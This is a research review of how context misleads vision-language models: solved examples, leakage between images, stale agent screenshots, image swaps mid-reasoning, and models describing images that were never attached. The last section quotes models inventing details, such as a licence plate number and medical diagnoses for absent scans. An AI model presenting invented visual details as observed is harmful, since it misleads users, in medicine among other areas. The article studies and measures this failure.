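|---|---|
| None | 32.1% |
| Animals, with leg counts | 54.4% |
| Plain shapes, with counts | 43.5% |
| Blank images, with the original answers | 28.4% |
| Animals, with colours | 34.6% |
| Plain shapes, with colours | 20.2% |

Solved examples of counting plain shapes produced about half the gain, even though they carry no information about unusual animals. That half probably came from directing the model to count. The other half may have come from practice with animals, from learning to distrust the usual answer, or from both. Replacing the example images with blank ones removed the gain entirely, although the text and answers stayed the same. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that blank example images made almost no difference.

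The researchers also checked whether the examples changed which parts of the current image the model used. They translated visual tokens into approximate words to separate tokens associated with the species, such as "peacock", from those associated with the visible legs. With examples, the model paid less attention to the species tokens and more to the leg tokens. In a separate test without examples, blocking the species tokens raised leg-counting accuracy from 32.1% to 46.3%, while blocking the same number of other visual tokens lowered it to 28.2%. The species tokens therefore contributed to the errors, but this doesn't prove that the examples worked by reducing their influence.

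Balanced examples also helped when the prompt encouraged the expected answer. Adding a sentence such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs" before the question lowered counting accuracy from 33.0% to 28.9%. When the prompt included 16 examples, accuracy was 51.0% with the sentence and 53.7% without it. The sentence is true of dogs in general, so it is a weaker cue than a false claim about the current picture.

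It is uncertain how much examples help different model families, because some of the study's figures are inconsistent. Wang and colleagues report overall gains of 9.7 to 30.3 points for five models with roughly 30 billion parameters. For InternVL3.5 38B, the reported overall gain is 18.3 points, but its gains on the five tasks range from 0.6 to 6.2 and can't average to 18.3. Qwen2.5-VL 32B has the same problem, with a reported overall gain of 15.5 points and no task gain above 4.4. Some figures for Qwen3-VL 32B also conflict. Its gain on contradictory colours is 15.3 points in one part of the study and 26.7 in another. The evidence that examples help is strongest for the larger Qwen3-VL models and Gemma-4 31B, which gained 34.4 points on counting.

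### When examples mislead and when they help

Wrong answers in the examples show how much a model relies on them. Xu and colleagues reversed the yes-or-no answers in eight examples and then asked a similar question about a new picture. When they chose the examples at random or by visual similarity, the models did not start giving reversed answers. When they chose examples with similar wording, the accuracy of the open models fell well below 50%, while GPT-4o continued to answer correctly. Xu and colleagues interpret the drop as the models learning the reversed rule, but the random examples demonstrated the same rule, so text matching is a more likely explanation. If similar questions tend to have the same true answer, a model that copies the reversed answer from the most similar question will usually be wrong.

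Larger models aren't always more resistant to misleading examples. Wang and colleagues shuffled the answers among 32 examples of simple tasks with abstract shapes. Qwen3-VL 235B's accuracy fell from 81.1% with no examples to 57.5% with the shuffled ones, while the 2B version's barely changed, from 63.7% to 63.4%. The larger model was better at using the relation between each picture and its answer, so it was more vulnerable when that relation was wrong.

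*Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models*, a 2025 study of tangram games, also found that models were overly sensitive to context. Earlier rounds of such a game work somewhat like solved examples, because they link a player's descriptions to particular figures. They help a model when the player refers to the same figure again, but can mislead it when they are irrelevant to the current round.

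Examples are most likely to bias a report when a model can get an answer from them without using the current picture. It can do this when one answer is much more common than the others, when a similar example comes last, or when an example asks the same question about a different image. Examples are more likely to get a model to use the picture when these cues don't predict the answer and each example's answer depends on what its image shows. Even then, they help only if the model can already do the visual task. Wang and colleagues' examples helped less with animals with four or five legs, where the model's counting was less reliable.

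These conditions come from experiments with quite different models. In the 2024 tests on IDEFICS, balancing the answers lowered accuracy, probably because it removed a useful shortcut. The Princeton experiment used only balanced examples, so it doesn't show whether newer models would follow the majority if one answer dominated. A developer can test a particular prompt by reordering its examples, changing which answer is most common, and replacing the example images with blank ones. If the answer about the current picture changes with the order or the majority, some of its content probably comes from the examples. If real example images improve the answers but blank ones don't, the model was using what the real images showed.

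## Earlier images that remain in the context

A model can attribute the content of one image in its context to another, even when no text describes the first image. This error is called cross-image leakage. A context can contain several images because users upload multiple photographs at once, agents collect a screenshot at every step, and search tools add pictures that the user may never see.

In the tulip example from Park and colleagues, the flower that the model wrongly adds depends on the second picture. When that picture shows red roses, the model chooses "yellow tulips and red roses". With blue irises it chooses "yellow tulips and blue irises", and with sunflowers it chooses "yellow tulips and sunflowers". The tulip picture stays the same, so the extra flower must come from the rest of the context. Each set of options included a caption that merged the two pictures, which made this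 mistake easy.

The visual tokens of all the pictures share one sequence, so the representation of the second picture can include content from the first, and the model can combine content from any of the pictures in its answer.

An example in *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate these possibilities. Qwen2.5-VL describes two pictures as both showing a man on a bicycle, although only the second does. Causal masking prevents the first picture's tokens from drawing on the second, so the mistake must have arisen later, when the model processed the question or wrote the answer. *Multi-image Hallucination*, a student project by Yao, Yao and Chi, describes a similar error by InternVL-2.5-8B. The model described a purple basketball jersey correctly when given one picture, but when given three, it described a purple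 jersey as having the white colour and "Golden State" lettering of the next one.

### Correct, swapped and merged captions

To test for leakage more systematically, Park and colleagues took 500 pairs of images from VisMin, a dataset of image pairs that differ in one small respect. For each pair, the model chose between a correct caption for the target image, a caption for the other image, and a caption that merged the two. They compared the probabilities the model gave these captions when it saw only the target and when it saw both images.

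With one image, Qwen2.5-VL-3B usually gave the correct caption a high probability. With both images, the probabilities of all three captions clustered around one third, so the model was close to guessing. The merged caption became more likely, but so did the swapped one. This result shows that the second image confused the model, but not that the model specifically merged the two images.

Among larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B also chose merged captions more often with two images, but Qwen3-VL-8B chose them less often. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy still fell from 85.30% to 76.66%, and since there were only three options, it must have chosen the other image's caption more often. It may have correctly described the wrong image because it failed to identify which one the question referred to. This still counts as cross-image leakage, but clearer labels might prevent it. They would do less for a model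 that blends the two images.

Park and colleagues also looked for mixing inside the models by measuring how similar the internal representations of different images were. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the average similarity (where 1 means identical direction) rose from 0.340 when the images were processed separately to 0.366 when they were processed together. It hardly changed in Qwen2.5-VL-7B (0.336 and 0.335), even though that model chose more merged captions, so similar representations can't fully explain the errors.

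### Showing the model one clear image at a time

Park and colleagues' remedy, FOCUS, runs the model several times on the same question. For $N$ images it makes $N$ versions of the input, each with one clear image and random noise mixed into the others. It also makes a version in which every image is noisy. The images stay in their original positions, so "the second image" still refers to the same picture. Each run gives every possible next token a score, and FOCUS combines the scores:

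$$\ell_{\text{final}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(\ell_i - \alpha\, \ell_{\text{noise}}\right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ contains the scores when only image $i$ is clear, $\ell_{\text{noise}}$ contains the scores from the all-noise version, and $\alpha$ sets how much of $\ell_{\text{noise}}$ to subtract. The subtraction is meant to remove answers caused by the noise.

The table shows some results from tests in which the model sees two images and a caption and has to choose the matching image. It scores a point only if it chooses correctly for both captions of a pair, so random guessing would score 25%. VisMin-Easy tests objects and their attributes, VisMin-Hard tests relations and counting, and Winoground uses pairs of captions that contain the same words in a different order.

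| Test | Model | Without FOCUS | With FOCUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | InternVL3-2B | 6.25 | 27.25 |
| Winoground | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 39.75 | 58.50 |
| Winoground | Qwen3-VL-32B | 54.75 | 70.50 |
| VisMin-Easy | InternVL3-2B | 29.96 | 74.33 |
| VisMin-Easy | Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.24 | 93.50 |
| VisMin-Hard | Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.65 | 59.13 |

The newer Qwen3-VL-8B gained almost nothing on VisMin-Easy, but it had little room to improve. Qwen3-VL-32B gained nearly 16 points on Winoground, so the benefit isn't limited to older or smaller models.

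Some of the gains may have little to do with leakage. A model that always names the first image scores zero on these tests, and a similar bias is the most likely reason that InternVL3-2B scored only 6.25% on Winoground. FOCUS raised that score to about the level of random guessing, which could mean only that the bias had weakened. On VisMin-Easy, the same model reached 74.33%, well above chance, so it was clearly using the images there.

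The amount of noise also affects what the results mean. The researchers tuned it for each model and test, and on Winoground the best setting for five of the six models in the main experiment replaced the other image with pure noise. With that setting, each run showed the model only one picture, which is enough to judge how well that picture fits a caption. On MIRB, a benchmark that often requires comparing images, the best settings left the other images largely visible, and the gains were small, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B rising from 50.53% to 52.30%. For three of the six models, the tuned value of $\alpha$ on MIRB was negative, so FOCUS added the noise scores instead of subtracting them, which doesn't fit the explanation for the subtraction.

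Qwen2.5-VL-7B did much worse on MIRB when it answered about each image separately and then combined its written answers, with accuracy falling to 38.18%. FOCUS avoids that loss but needs $N+1$ runs. Running them in parallel took 1.96 seconds for two images, compared with 1.87 for the ordinary method, and 14.26 for sixteen, compared with 2.47.

### The tokens that separate images

Many models use special tokens to mark where each image begins and ends. These delimiter tokens contain no visual content of their own. Some models, such as LLaVA-OneVision, use an ordinary line break instead.

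Lee and colleagues examined how the delimiter tokens around each image affect attention in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. With the delimiters in place, visual tokens attended mostly to others from the same image. Removing the delimiters or replacing them with another special token largely eliminated this separation between images. Accuracy on Mantis-Eval, a set of questions about several images, fell from 59.91% to 53.46% without delimiters and to 53.92% with the replacement. Lee and colleagues describe this as a loss of about 10 percentage points, but their figures show about 6 points, or roughly 10% of the original accuracy. Part of the drop could also come from the unfamiliar input, since the model was trained on images with delimiters around them.

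A delimiter seems to label the tokens of its image. The tokens of the third image, for example, give most of their delimiter attention to the third delimiter, so they all receive nearly the same addition to their representations. In one measurement, this addition was about 15 times as large as the one from the second delimiter and 30 times as large as the one from the first. The shared addition helps the model treat the tokens as parts of one image.

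The delimiter tags don't fully separate the images, so Lee and colleagues strengthened the tags by multiplying their internal vectors by a number greater than one. The tags then drew more attention, which left less for other images because attention weights sum to one. Attention from the third image to each of the first two fell by about half, while attention within the third image hardly changed.

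The method raised accuracy on Mantis-Eval from 59.91% to 63.13% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 74.19% to 75.58% for the 72B version. Scaling the first token of the sequence instead raised the 3B model's accuracy only to 60.37%, so the choice of token matters. On other benchmarks, gains ranged from zero to about 5 points, and a few scores fell slightly. The method adds no measurable running time.

Halving the attention between images therefore corrected only a small share of the 3B model's errors. Attention between images may not be their main cause, as the bicycle example also suggests. However, Mantis-Eval measures overall accuracy, and many of the model's errors on it may have nothing to do with leakage.

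### Earlier steps of a task

An agent that works through a task in steps receives a new image after each action. The earlier images were accurate when they arrived but may now be out of date. If a model moves a block and then describes it in its old position, the error comes from an earlier image.

A model may need old images to learn the layout of a maze or the effect of its own actions, so removing all of them isn't a good solution. In *VisGym*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much history is useful on four interactive tasks: a maze, a sliding-block puzzle, a simulated robot arm, and a matchstick that the model has to move and rotate. They gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-235B and GLM-4.5V the current turn alone, the last two turns, the last four, or the whole history. The models generally did best with about four turns and worse with the whole history, even though it fitted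 within their context limits.

The pattern varied between tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept improving with more history in the maze but did worse with more history on the sliding-block puzzle. GPT-5 benefited from a long history in the matchstick task, where the model isn't told how far each command will move the stick and has to work it out from earlier moves.

The researchers attribute the decline to irrelevant or stale observations, but each removed turn also contained the model's action and the text feedback on it. The model might have been repeating an old action rather than misreading the current image. The experiment measured only task completion, so it doesn't show how often models reported objects in their old positions.

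A better control removes the old images and keeps the text. Yang, Naharas and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space*, gave a model the first three, five or seven steps of a correct solution, with pictures of the intermediate stages, and let it finish the problem. They removed these pictures in one condition, and in another placed each on a larger grey background, which added irrelevant visual content without changing the useful part. The table gives percent accuracy on object counting.

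| Steps given | Pictures kept | Pictures removed | Grey background added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 56 | 46 |
| 5 | 60 | 62 | 56 |
| 7 | 60 | 66 | 58 |

The pictures helped after three steps and hurt slightly after seven. The same change appeared in the game Connect Four, with 8% against 4% after three steps and 14% against 16% after seven. These differences may be partly due to chance. Every percentage is even, as it would be if each test had 50 problems, and a six-point gap would then be only three problems.

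The grey background contains nothing that the model could mistake for part of the problem, yet it lowered accuracy in every condition, by as much as 18 points. Old images can therefore reduce accuracy just by adding visual tokens, without passing on any false content, so a fall in accuracy after a long visual history is not enough to establish carryover.

### Agents that operate a screen

Agents that use a computer through screenshots have the same problem, because menus open and close, windows move and buttons disappear. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, with and without full screenshots from relevant past runs. A language model labelled the failures, and one run could have several labels.

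| Type of failure | Without old screenshots | With old screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the task or the next step | 82.6% | 75.0% |
| Misreading the current screen | 73.1% | 69.6% |
| Missing an operation hidden in a menu or shortcut | 67.1% | 78.8% |
| Choosing the right target but missing it | 27.5% | 36.1% |

Misreadings fell slightly, which suggests that the agent did not often mistake the old screens for the current one. The rise in missed clicks could be a form of carryover, since an agent might click where the button was in an old screenshot. It could also come from the extra visual tokens, as with the grey background. Choi and colleagues favour distraction as the explanation. They found that the task success rate was a third higher with small crops around the relevant controls than with full screenshots. They didn't count how often the agent named or clicked something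 that appeared only in an old screenshot.

Sometimes the agent's software, not the model, supplies the outdated information. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) traces 88 of 335 failures (26.3%) to screen information that was outdated, nonexistent or linked to the wrong target. In one agent, a tool always reported a screen size of 1920 by 1080 pixels, regardless of the real size. A model that read its input perfectly could still fail under these conditions, so the 26.3% is not a rate of context carryover.

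### Retrieved text and diagrams

Many systems search a collection of documents and add the best matches to the prompt before the model answers. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Educational Textbook Question Answering* (Alawwad, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions from school science lessons. For questions about a diagram, the system placed retrieved lesson paragraphs and similar diagrams before the question.

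Llama 3.2 Vision answered 74.37% of the diagram questions in the test set correctly without the added material. Adding one paragraph and one image lowered this to 20.76%, and adding three of each lowered it to 15.28%. LLaVA-1.5 fell only from 40.15% to 37.35%.

A score of 15.28% is surprisingly low, because random guessing among four options would give 25%. A model that had simply stopped using the diagram should have scored about 25%, as Llama did on a separate validation set, where its score fell from 74.07% to 25.93%. The test score suggests that either something biased the model toward wrong options or the scoring rejected some of its answers.

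The scoring may have rejected some answers because of their format. The prompt asked for a single letter, and the scoring required an exact match, so "The answer is b" could count as wrong even when b was right. Longer prompts might have made the model ignore the instruction more often. The researchers don't report how many replies were unusable. When they trained Llama on prompts with the same layout, its score on diagram questions recovered to 63.71%, but that training would have taught it both to answer with a letter and to use the right material.

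Llama's accuracy fell less on questions without a diagram, from 74.28% to 61.50%, although they were scored the same way and also came with up to three retrieved paragraphs and images. A general failure to answer with one letter or to handle several images would have lowered scores on both kinds of question. Format is therefore unlikely to explain the whole fall on diagram questions, unless the model had trouble with the format specifically when the question had its own diagram.

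Another possibility is that Llama answered about the wrong diagram, since the search retrieved diagrams that resembled the one in the question. Suppose the question is what label C points to, and a similar diagram uses C for another part. Reading the wrong diagram would then lead to a specific wrong answer, and scores could fall below chance. Alawwad and colleagues instead emphasise the text. In the errors they examined, the model often relied on keywords in a paragraph or followed a general statement rather than what the diagram showed.

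The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it always added text and images together. Adding only the paragraphs, or replacing the retrieved diagrams with blank images, would separate the effects of the text and the images. Counting the unusable replies would show how much the format contributed.

### Earlier scans and reports in radiology

Radiologists compare a new scan with earlier ones to see whether a disease has progressed, so a patient's history is useful to a system that writes radiology reports. But the system may repeat a finding that has since disappeared, for example by reporting fluid around a lung after the fluid has drained.

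Earlier images or reports seem to help these systems describe change. In *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026), models that received either did better on sentences about change than models that received neither. Libra, the best model on language measures, still scored only 12.7 out of 100 on these sentences for overlap with the radiologist's wording, compared with 23.6 for whole reports. These scores don't measure how often a model repeats an outdated finding, and copying from an earlier report could even raise them when the patient's condition hasn't changed.

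Radiologists make a similar error, called satisfaction of report, when they follow a mistake in a colleague's earlier report. *Natural Language Processing and Graph Theory* reports that a study by Kim and Mansfield attributed 6% of radiology errors to this cause and 5% to failing to consult earlier scans that could have led to the right diagnosis.

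## Images replaced after the model has begun to reason

When an earlier image is still in the context, a model that reports its content may simply be using the wrong image. Removing the earlier image rules this out, so if the model still reports something that only that image showed, the content almost certainly came from the text the model had written about the image.

Shi and colleagues built a test called VisualSwap on this idea. A model $\mathcal{M}$ receives image $I_a$ and a question $Q$, and writes its reasoning and answer, $R_a$. The researchers then put a similar image, $I_b$, in place of the first, add a short sentence $P$ to the end of the reasoning, and let the model continue:

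$$R_a = \mathcal{M}(I_a, Q), \qquad R_b = \mathcal{M}(I_b, Q, R_a \oplus P)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. The added sentence is written as if the model had decided to look again for mistakes: "Wait, let me check the figure again." The model processes the whole sequence from scratch with the new image in place, so no visual tokens or stored computations from the first image remain. The sequence still contains a piece of the model's own reasoning, which misdescribes the new image.

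One question asks whether the bar labelled "Burlywood" is the shortest in a chart. The researchers swapped the chart for one in which the correct answer changed from no to yes, but the model repeated the bar lengths from the first chart and again answered no. The model did better when the researchers replaced a parabola with a V-shaped graph. It described the new graph correctly, wrote that it had misidentified the function, and changed its answer.

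### The image pairs

The test set, VS-Bench, has 800 pairs of images, 200 from each of four benchmarks of mathematical and expert-level visual questions (MathVista, MathVerse, MathVision and MMMU-Pro). The second image in each pair is the benchmark's original. Annotators made the first by editing the original with Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro. They changed a detail that determines the answer and kept the layout and resolution the same.

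Five volunteers each examined 50 image pairs to check that the differences were visible. In every pair, they found the detail that mattered to the question. But they knew there was a difference to find, so the check doesn't show how often a person would notice an unannounced swap.

In the control described earlier, the two images were about equally difficult when models saw them alone. The gap between them was larger on some individual benchmarks, reaching 12 points for Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking on MathVision. The swap lowered that model's score there by 43 points.

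### Thinking and instruction-tuned models

Shi and colleagues tested 15 open models. Most came in two versions. The thinking version is trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, while the instruction-tuned version usually answers more directly. For the six models with one version of each kind, the table shows percent accuracy on the second image when it was shown alone and after the swap.

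| Model | Instruction-tuned, alone | Instruction-tuned, after swap | Thinking, alone | Thinking, after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.1 | 46.6 | 76.0 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 70.5 | 49.6 | 81.1 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.6 | 61.8 | 84.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 81.1 | 61.3 | 88.8 | 34.1 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B | 63.3 | 29.0 | 79.9 | 19.6 |
| Kimi-VL | 48.4 | 21.4 | 69.8 | 27.4 |

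All 15 models lost accuracy after the image was swapped, and the thinking versions lost more. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-32B lost 48.3 points, and the instruction-tuned version lost 17.9. The nearly threefold difference that Shi and colleagues report holds only for the three larger Qwen3-VL models. For the others, the ratio was between 1.1 and 1.8. Thinking models also had more correct answers to lose, and in the Kimi pair the thinking version was still more accurate after the swap. But a higher starting score can't explain the results for the Qwen3-VL and ERNIE pairs, where the thinking version started higher and ended lower.

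The paper's tables are inconsistent about which image some of the starting scores belong to. If the labels in the comparison of the two images are right, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking scored 84.4% on the second image alone and lost 50.3 points instead of about 55. The inconsistency makes little difference to the result.

The researchers conclude that larger models are no less vulnerable, but their Qwen3-VL results support this only for the thinking versions. The 8B thinking model lost about 39 points, and the three larger ones lost between 48 and 55. The larger instruction-tuned models lost slightly less than the 8B version (18 to 21 points, compared with 22.5), and accuracy after the swap rose from 46.6% at 8 billion parameters to 61.3% at 235 billion.

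Accuracy can fall after the swap for reasons other than carryover from the first image. In *Recompute or Reuse?*, Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested where the wrong answers came from, using the same 800 pairs and 16 open models. They kept only the pairs for which a model answered correctly about each image alone, then counted how often it gave the first image's answer after the swap. This flip rate, defined earlier, was 47.2% for the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-32B and 19.6% for the instruction-tuned version. For the 8B versions, it was 56.2% and 27.6%. Much of the loss is therefore carryover, and the thinking models were more prone to it.

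The instruction-tuned 8B model gave the old answer 27.6% of the time in this experiment, but it must have done so at least 73% of the time in another of Fan and colleagues' experiments, which appears to use the same set-up. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore more reliable than the rates themselves.

### Saying "let me check" and looking

To test whether the words "let me check the figure again" make a model look at the image, Fan and colleagues replaced them with "Let me continue the reasoning," which doesn't mention the image. In four Qwen3-VL models, the rates of old and new answers changed by at most 0.8 points, so mentioning the figure had no measurable effect.

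A user's request to check the image again had a large effect. Shi and colleagues ended the model's first response after $R_a$ and added a user turn, "Check the image again and re-examine," which did not mention that the image had changed. They also tried an empty user turn, to test whether the change of speaker was enough, and a message inside the model's own response that warned of an image mismatch and told the model to inspect the image again. The table gives percent accuracy on the second image.

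| Model | Image alone | Model's own "let me check" | Warning in the model's response | Empty user turn | User asks for a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, instruction-tuned | 69.1 | 46.6 | 48.4 | 48.6 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, thinking | 76.0 | 36.6 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, instruction-tuned | 81.1 | 61.3 | 63.1 | 64.0 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, thinking | 88.8 | 34.1 | 47.8 | 37.9 | 85.4 |

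The largest thinking model's recovery to 85.4% is better evidence than the recovery in the last turn of MM-Snowball, because here the question stayed the same. Neither the warning nor the empty turn produced a recovery nearly as large, so the effect seems to depend on having both a user turn and a meaningful request. However, the researchers did not put the same sentence in both places, and an instruction to check may work better than a remark about checking wherever it appears.

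Fan and colleagues' results on new turns are mixed. When a new user turn repeated the question, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B gave the correct answer only 22.6% of the time, which seems to contradict the 67.5% in the table. But it gave the old answer only 7.0% of the time. The other 70% or so of its replies matched neither answer, as would happen if they stopped before reaching one. The new turn may therefore have removed most of the carryover without restoring accuracy. In a small preliminary test on the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a new turn did not reliably increase correct answers and raised the rate of old answers by 19.5 points. That test used a simple scoring rule, which disagreed with the study's final grader on about a quarter of the outputs in a later check.

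### The attention measurements

Shi and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of request to how much the model attends to the image. They sampled 100 cases and averaged the attention to visual tokens over the 100 tokens before and after each request. In one middle layer of Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, the average rose from 1.35 to 2.41 after the model's own "let me check". It rose about twice as much, from 0.65 to 2.85, after the user's request.

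Most of that difference comes from the lower starting point. After the request, the two scores were fairly close. In another of the four layers they were almost identical (1.20 and 1.21), even though accuracy was 34.1% in one condition and 85.4% in the other. In the 8B models, attention was clearly higher after the user's request.

The starting scores are also puzzling. Causal masking prevents the request from affecting earlier tokens, so the two starting scores should be the same if the preceding text is the same. They nearly are in the instruction-tuned models, but in the thinking models the score before the user's request is much lower than the other in every layer. The samples or the text may have differed. The chat formats of some thinking models delete earlier reasoning when a new user turn begins. Shi and colleagues state that the reasoning stayed in place, but if part of it was lost,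 some of the thinking models' recovery came from removing the misleading text. This problem is less likely to have affected the instruction-tuned models' smaller recoveries of 12 and 17 points.

Too little attention to the image causes some of the errors. When the researchers doubled the attention weights on the image while the model continued, accuracy after the swap rose from 36.6% to 54.8% in the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B and from 46.6% to 54.5% in the instruction-tuned one. The thinking model still scored 21 points lower than it did on the image alone. *Remember-R1* (2026) and *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026), among others, also find that attention to the image declines over a long answer, but *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* cautions that lower attention doesn't prove that the answer depends less on the image.

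### How much of the reasoning remains, and which part

Shi and colleagues varied how much of the first reasoning the model kept before the swap. On the MathVerse questions, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking changed as follows:

| Share of the reasoning kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 96.5% |
| 25% | 58.5% |
| 50% | 39.0% |
| 75% | 27.0% |
| All | 22.5% |

The first quarter of the text did the most damage and the last quarter the least. This fits an explanation based on content, since a model usually describes a diagram before it calculates anything, and swapping the image makes that description false. Length alone would not obviously produce this pattern, but keeping more of the text changes both its length and its content.

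Fan and colleagues tested which parts of a model's earlier reasoning keep it giving the old answer after the image is replaced. They used fixed rules to mark every sentence that contained evidence for the old answer, such as a number, a visual term or a step of reasoning. They then deleted either these sentences or a similar length of other text. Averaged over 16 models, the old answer appeared in 77.1% of replies when they deleted other text and in 14.6% when they deleted the evidence. Correct answers rose from 15.8% to 59.5%, while replies that matched neither answer rose from 8.6% to 26.5%. Deleting only the statement of the final answer had little average effect on which answer the models preferred. The models apparently derived the old answer again from written observations that no longer matched the picture, rather than just repeating it. It is hard to say which observations mattered,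 because the rules marked any sentence with a number or a word like "so" as evidence.

Carryover was also more common when the first reasoning was longer. Fan and colleagues divided each model's cases into four groups by the length of that reasoning, and the old answer appeared in 31.1% of the shortest group and 45.9% of the longest. Harder questions probably produce longer reasoning, so this doesn't show that length is the cause. Length may still help explain the thinking models' larger losses, since they write more about the image before the swap.

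The old reasoning could still influence a model after it had corrected its answer. Fan and colleagues took corrected replies, deleted the new sentences about the second image, and let the models continue with that image still in the context. The models gave the old answer in 69.0% of cases, compared with 7.2% when the old reasoning was absent. When models had not corrected themselves and the next question required a further step, such as doubling the answer, they based 54.1% of their replies on the old value, compared with 8.8% without the old reasoning.

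### Objections to the swap

Users don't normally replace an image in the middle of a model's response, so the model's earlier reading of the image usually still applies. When the image is replaced, the model gets no notice of the change. Relying on a long, careful analysis over a second look could be reasonable, as long as the second look would only repeat the first.

This defence is weaker when the two images are unrelated. Shi and colleagues tested such swaps, using a language model to judge whether each reply showed that the model had detected the change. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking detected it in 35.6% of cases after its own "let me check" and in 98.3% after a user's request to look again. Since the user's request doesn't reveal the swap either, the lack of a warning can't be the whole reason for the failure. However, the request may hint that something is wrong.

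The inserted sentence is artificial too, but it resembles what the models write themselves. Such phrases appeared in 87% to 97% of responses, although the instruction-tuned models needed a prompt to produce them. When the researchers swapped the image at a point where the model had written such a phrase itself, the instruction-tuned models were less accurate than in the standard test, while the thinking models were about as accurate. Ten different wordings of the inserted sentence gave similar results.

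The best answer to the objection that image swaps are artificial is an experiment by Fan and colleagues that left the images unchanged. They collected questions that four Qwen3-VL models had answered wrongly in normal use and asked the models to check the image, with or without their earlier reasoning in the context. The thinking version of the 32B model corrected 25.6% of its errors with the reasoning and 52.0% without it. The instruction-tuned version corrected 42.3% and 61.4%, respectively. Some of these errors were probably mistakes in calculation rather than in reading the image, so the difference isn't purely visual carryover. But it shows that a model's own reasoning can make its errors harder to correct even when the image stays the same.

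The evidence is limited to open models because the swap requires researchers to insert text into a model's unfinished response, which the developers of closed models don't allow. On Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Shi and colleagues could test only the condition with a new user request, sending the second image in a new turn and using the summary of the model's reasoning that Google provides. Gemini's accuracy nearly recovered, at 86.1% compared with 88.5% on the image alone. But the open models also did well in this condition, and failed when they continued without a new request.

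## Descriptions given when there is no image

In the swap experiments, the model always had an image to examine. A request can also refer to an image that is missing because the user forgot to attach it, the upload failed or a program dropped it. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro "What is the license plate number shown?" without attaching a photograph, it answered that the number was BYR 3342 and the plate was from Texas.

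The model's description was a fabrication because it presented invented details as visible. The model could instead have reported that there was no image, or made an open guess, for example that it had no photograph but Texas plates often have three letters and four digits. An open guess could contain the same plate number, but the user would know that the number didn't come from a picture. A fabricated description misleads the user about this even when the number happens to be right.

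Asadi and colleagues use "mirage" for a confident description of an image that doesn't exist, and "hallucination" for smaller inventions, such as adding an object to a real picture. In a mirage, the model is wrong about what it has received, and the rest of the conversation then depends on the nonexistent image.

### How often models describe a missing image

To measure this, the researchers wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images that were not provided, with ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, handwriting, circuit diagrams and paintings. They sent the questions without further instructions to versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 then checked whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed doubt, and replies with neither counted as mirages. On average, the models produced mirages more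 than 60% of the time.

The grading could make the rate too high or too low. A refusal to interpret a scan for safety reasons could count as a description if it didn't mention that the scan was missing, while a hedged description of an imaginary scan would not count.

The mirage rate depended heavily on the surrounding text. When the researchers added an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Developers use such instructions to make models rely on the image, but here the instruction also implied that an image was present. The models reported the missing image more often in the companies' chat applications than through the developer interface. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" largely removed that difference.

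The researchers included a similar line when they asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a missing medical image and give a final diagnosis. They repeated the request 200 times for each of five image types. Many replies reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis, but more named a disease overall, and the frequent diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The wording may have contributed to this, because someone who asks for a diagnosis of "my skin mole" probably has a reason to worry, so disease is a more likely answer than it would be for a random photograph of skin. Asking for a neutral description would help show how much of the bias came from the request.

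### Benchmark accuracy without images

Asadi and colleagues also tested four models on six benchmarks and divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. As reported earlier, this ratio averaged 70% to 80%, but it ranged from about 60% on some benchmarks to 99% on others, with medical benchmarks near the top.

For three of the benchmarks, the study also reports how many questions three models answered correctly without images. The table shows these counts as percentages. MicroVQA is about microscope images, MedXpertQA-MM is about medicine, and MMMU-Pro covers 30 academic subjects.

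| Model | Images | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Without | 43.8 | 43.9 | 47.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | With | 61.5 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Without | 44.9 | 49.2 | 49.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | With | 63.5 | 65.9 | 68.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Without | 32.1 | 37.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | With | 68.8 | 77.8 | 81.0 |

Asadi and colleagues write that accuracy without images was higher in every case than the gain from adding them. By these figures, that is false for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, where adding images raised the model's accuracy by more than it had scored without them.

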